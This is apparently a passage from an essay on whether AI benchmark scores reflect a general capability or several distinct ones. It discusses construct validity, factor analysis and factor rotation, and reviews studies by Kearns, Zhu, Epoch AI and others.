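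Later work made some of the jumps look less surprising. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model. Using only the weaker models, they fitted curves that predicted how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks, including some that Wei's team had called emergent. These curves were more accurate than predictions from model size or training computation alone. The result covers only the tasks they tested, but it shows that a capability can seem to appear suddenly because researchers were tracking a quantity that predicts it poorly.

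### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as openness to experience. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Two especially important kinds of evidence are that tests of the same construct agree with one another (convergent validity) and that they agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). If models' scores on one mathematics test predicted their scores on history quizzes just as accurately as their scores on other mathematics tests, we would have evidence that some models are good at benchmarks, but no evidence of a separate mathematical capability.

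Many benchmark designers provide no evidence that their benchmark measures the capability it is meant to measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites an audit in which Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, so for nearly half, a reader has little beyond the benchmark's name and the look of its questions to connect the score with the capability. Only 16% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test when comparing models.

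Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The benchmarks therefore have some discriminant validity, but not much.

### Factors and their rotation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor to explain it. A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from correlations among test scores. The basic model is

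x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its list of factor values, and e is the error, which covers anything specific to one benchmark. Each entry in the table L is a loading, the strength of the connection between one benchmark and one factor. Researchers know only the scores and have to estimate everything else.

The estimates are not unique. If R is any rotation, then

Lf = (LR⁻¹)(Rf)

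so we can rotate the factors, adjust the loadings to match, and predict exactly the same scores. (The coordinates of a language model's residual stream allow the same freedom.) Suppose that we have two mathematics tests and two coding tests, and scale all the scores and factors to have a variance of 1. These two sets of loadings, which differ by a rotation of 45 degrees, fit equally well:

| Benchmarks | Maths factor | Coding factor | General factor | Maths-versus-coding factor |
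|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maths tests | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Both coding tests | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

With uncorrelated factors, we get the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. For the two maths tests, the first description gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the second gives 0.71² + 0.42², which is also 0.68. For a maths test and a coding test, both give 0.32, so no set of scores could help us choose between the descriptions. Yet in the first description each factor explains half of the shared variance, while in the second a general factor explains 74% of it. Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, which is a reasonable convention.

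They also have to decide how many factors to keep. Earlier studies reviewed by Kearns and Zhu reached very different numbers. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence with several separate abilities, could not fit it to their data, and settled on a general factor and one narrower factor. Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight factors.

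| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Part of the variation comes from the rule for keeping a factor. One common rule keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. A stricter one, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a musical factor can't appear unless some of the benchmarks test music.

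### Model size and the general factor

Kearns suspected that the general factor in such studies was a stand-in for model size. His tasks came from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and ranged from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. A curve based on the number of weights in each model accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor.

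Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and converted the scores to a logit scale, on which the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusory proxy for size.

His results do not quite support this. When he used the logit scale without including model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size had almost no further effect. The three new factors also still correlated with size.

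Model size explains some of the correlation between scores on different tasks. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from a model's size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still substantial, so models of similar size also differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

The three factors may plausibly be separate capabilities. The first is strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second in tasks such as recognising sarcasm and judging causes, and the third in tasks that require keeping track of many changes. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. On held-out tasks, Kearns's model predicted scores with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

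### Two tests that disagree

Zhu studied more recent models. Their developers mostly keep the number of weights secret, so Zhu used release date where Kearns had used size. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses with numerical thresholds, and then on 6 July 2026 saved a copy of a public leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Removing models and benchmarks with too few scores left twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and these made up the complete grid for the main analysis.

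Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept a single factor. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, and random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold for random data. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it explained 74.5% of the shared variance.

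That percentage depends on several choices in the analysis. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration per model, to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores, and to 91.8% when Zhu put the scores on a logit scale. The logit scale therefore strengthened the dominant factor in Zhu's data, although it had broken up the one in Kearns's. Zhu also calculated the percentage before rotating the factors, and rotation would have changed it.

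Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The plan had set a threshold of 15, so Zhu counts this hypothesis as not met. The uncertainty matters more than the near miss, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Even a large drop could not have shown that the general factor was an accident of timing, because newer models tend to be better and the adjustment also removes that real progress.

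Zhu then asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something of their own, using two tests.

The structural test checks whether the four economic benchmarks form a separate factor. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment, so they do not. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, all four had their highest loadings on the same one. But it would be hard to call this an economic factor, because a coding test that Zhu had not classed as economic also loaded heavily on it (0.82), as did a test of broad knowledge (0.69).

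The predictive test hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, since the average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). By this test, models differ in more than one way that helps predict their scores.

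Two details limit what we can conclude about economic work in particular. The gain appeared with linear methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, which fitted the economic scores less well. The gain was also slightly larger, at 0.048, for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the additional structure seems to extend across the whole set.

The tests give different results because their standards differ. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from noise, but a much smaller one can still improve a prediction. A sharper test, which Zhu did not run, would be to hide all four economic benchmarks at once. If the remaining eight predicted them much less accurately, the economic benchmarks would probably have something in common that the others lack.

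### One scale for every model

Epoch AI summarises each model with a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, these models should score about 23% and 88%. The method can therefore compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models and benchmarks link them.

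The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This is a harmless convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Using only one number is a more serious assumption. Ho and colleagues say that it is false and that they chose it for simplicity, but it still works well. About 250 fitted numbers summarise 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. By Dennett's standard of compression, the general scale has a good claim to be a real pattern in the scores.

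The errors follow a pattern, however. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one dominant dimension in the index's data and a second, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. If this second dimension reflects what particular companies choose to work on, it may be a fact about the industry more than about how abilities depend on one another, and a new company with different priorities could change it.

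The first dimension may also partly reflect which models were compared. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models compared come from a wide range of dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A buyer choosing among models released in the same month should expect weaker correlations.

### A common factor without a common mechanism

A strong general factor does not show that models contain something like general intelligence that produces their success on every test, because the correlations could arise in other ways.

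Children with larger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Similarly, a company that spends more on its next model may buy better mathematics data, better programming data and more computing power. The model's mathematics and programming scores would then rise together even if it handled the two subjects in entirely separate ways. Adjusting for a model's age or size removes only part of this effect, since two models of the same age and size may have had very different budgets.

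Another possible explanation goes back to Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark draws equally on a random 80 of them, any two benchmarks share about 64 skills, and their scores correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. This is almost exactly the average correlation that Zhu found. A factor analysis would show one dominant factor, even though the scores depend only on 100 unrelated skills.

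The same score can also come from different strengths and weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues report a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but their own tests show that it can hide large differences in what people and models find hard. In the search for hidden tokens, eleven human volunteers did very well once they could see a record of their earlier moves, so remembering had been the hard part. Several models had the full record and still scored near zero on the harder picture version because they had trouble using the information they had been given. If all we know is that a person and a model both scored 0.5, we shouldn't expect the same remedy to help both.

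Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, conclude that researchers should measure generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a range of tasks, instead of looking for an underlying intelligence. They compare this with building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can test how well it plays all three without supposing it has a quantity of "athletic intelligence".

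Measuring generality by average performance across tasks avoids a doubtful assumption about the model's internal workings, but someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time at handball and 30% at polo averages 60% if the two games count equally. The same robot averages 84% if handball makes up nine tenths of the tasks. Generality in this sense is useful and measurable, but it is partly a convention because it depends on these decisions.

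Experiments on the models themselves could show whether a common mechanism exists. A researcher might train a model further on mathematics alone and see whether its programming improves, or weaken one internal component and see whether many scores fall together. A shared fall in scores would not be enough evidence, because damaging the part of a network that reads in the text would lower every score, and that part is not general intelligence. The researcher would also have to show that differences in the proposed mechanism explain why some undamaged models do better than others.

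### Capabilities under the four tests

Once researchers have fixed the system, prompt, task and scoring rule, a model's success rate passes the dependence test, because they cannot change it by wanting a different result. Whether the model "has" the capability is less independent, since it also depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. The choice often makes no practical difference. For example, no sensible threshold or metric would make GPT-2 a better mathematician than GPT-5. The choice matters most for models near the threshold, which are also the ones regulators and developers argue about.

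Capabilities do poorly on the boundary test. If we replace couplings with Epoch AI's median correlations, the score we used for Simon's building, where 1 meant no real rooms, is 0.79/0.68, or about 1.2. The comparison is loose because correlations between benchmark scores are not couplings between parts. The models' wide range of release dates may also hide boundaries that would appear among models of the same age. But on present evidence, the line between mathematical and programming ability, for example, depends a good deal on how people classify tasks.

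**Identity.** A general factor recurs in studies with different models and benchmarks, so it passes this test as a statistical pattern. The narrower factors have not yet passed. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the factors appeared to be practical work, academic knowledge and hard physics problems, which do not obviously match Kearns's three groups. The studies used different benchmarks, so this mismatch does not refute the narrower factors. A capability in a single model can also fail the test if the model succeeds on familiar questions but fails on new ones of the same kind.

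The decomposition test gives a mixed result. General capability has a predictive role of its own. Ho and colleagues used a single capability score to predict models' time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task would take a person. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But Zhu's several factors predicted slightly more than one average did, so a single score does not capture everything. Because factors can be rotated, correlations among scores alone also cannot show that there is only one right way to divide capabilities.

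Interventions may do better in particular cases. Suppose a model can add positive numbers but not negative ones. If further training on negative numbers improves only those sums, and disabling some component harms only the positive ones, there are probably two capabilities with one name. If training on either kind of sum improves both, and disabling a component never affects one without the other, it makes more sense to speak of a single capability that the model has only partly acquired.
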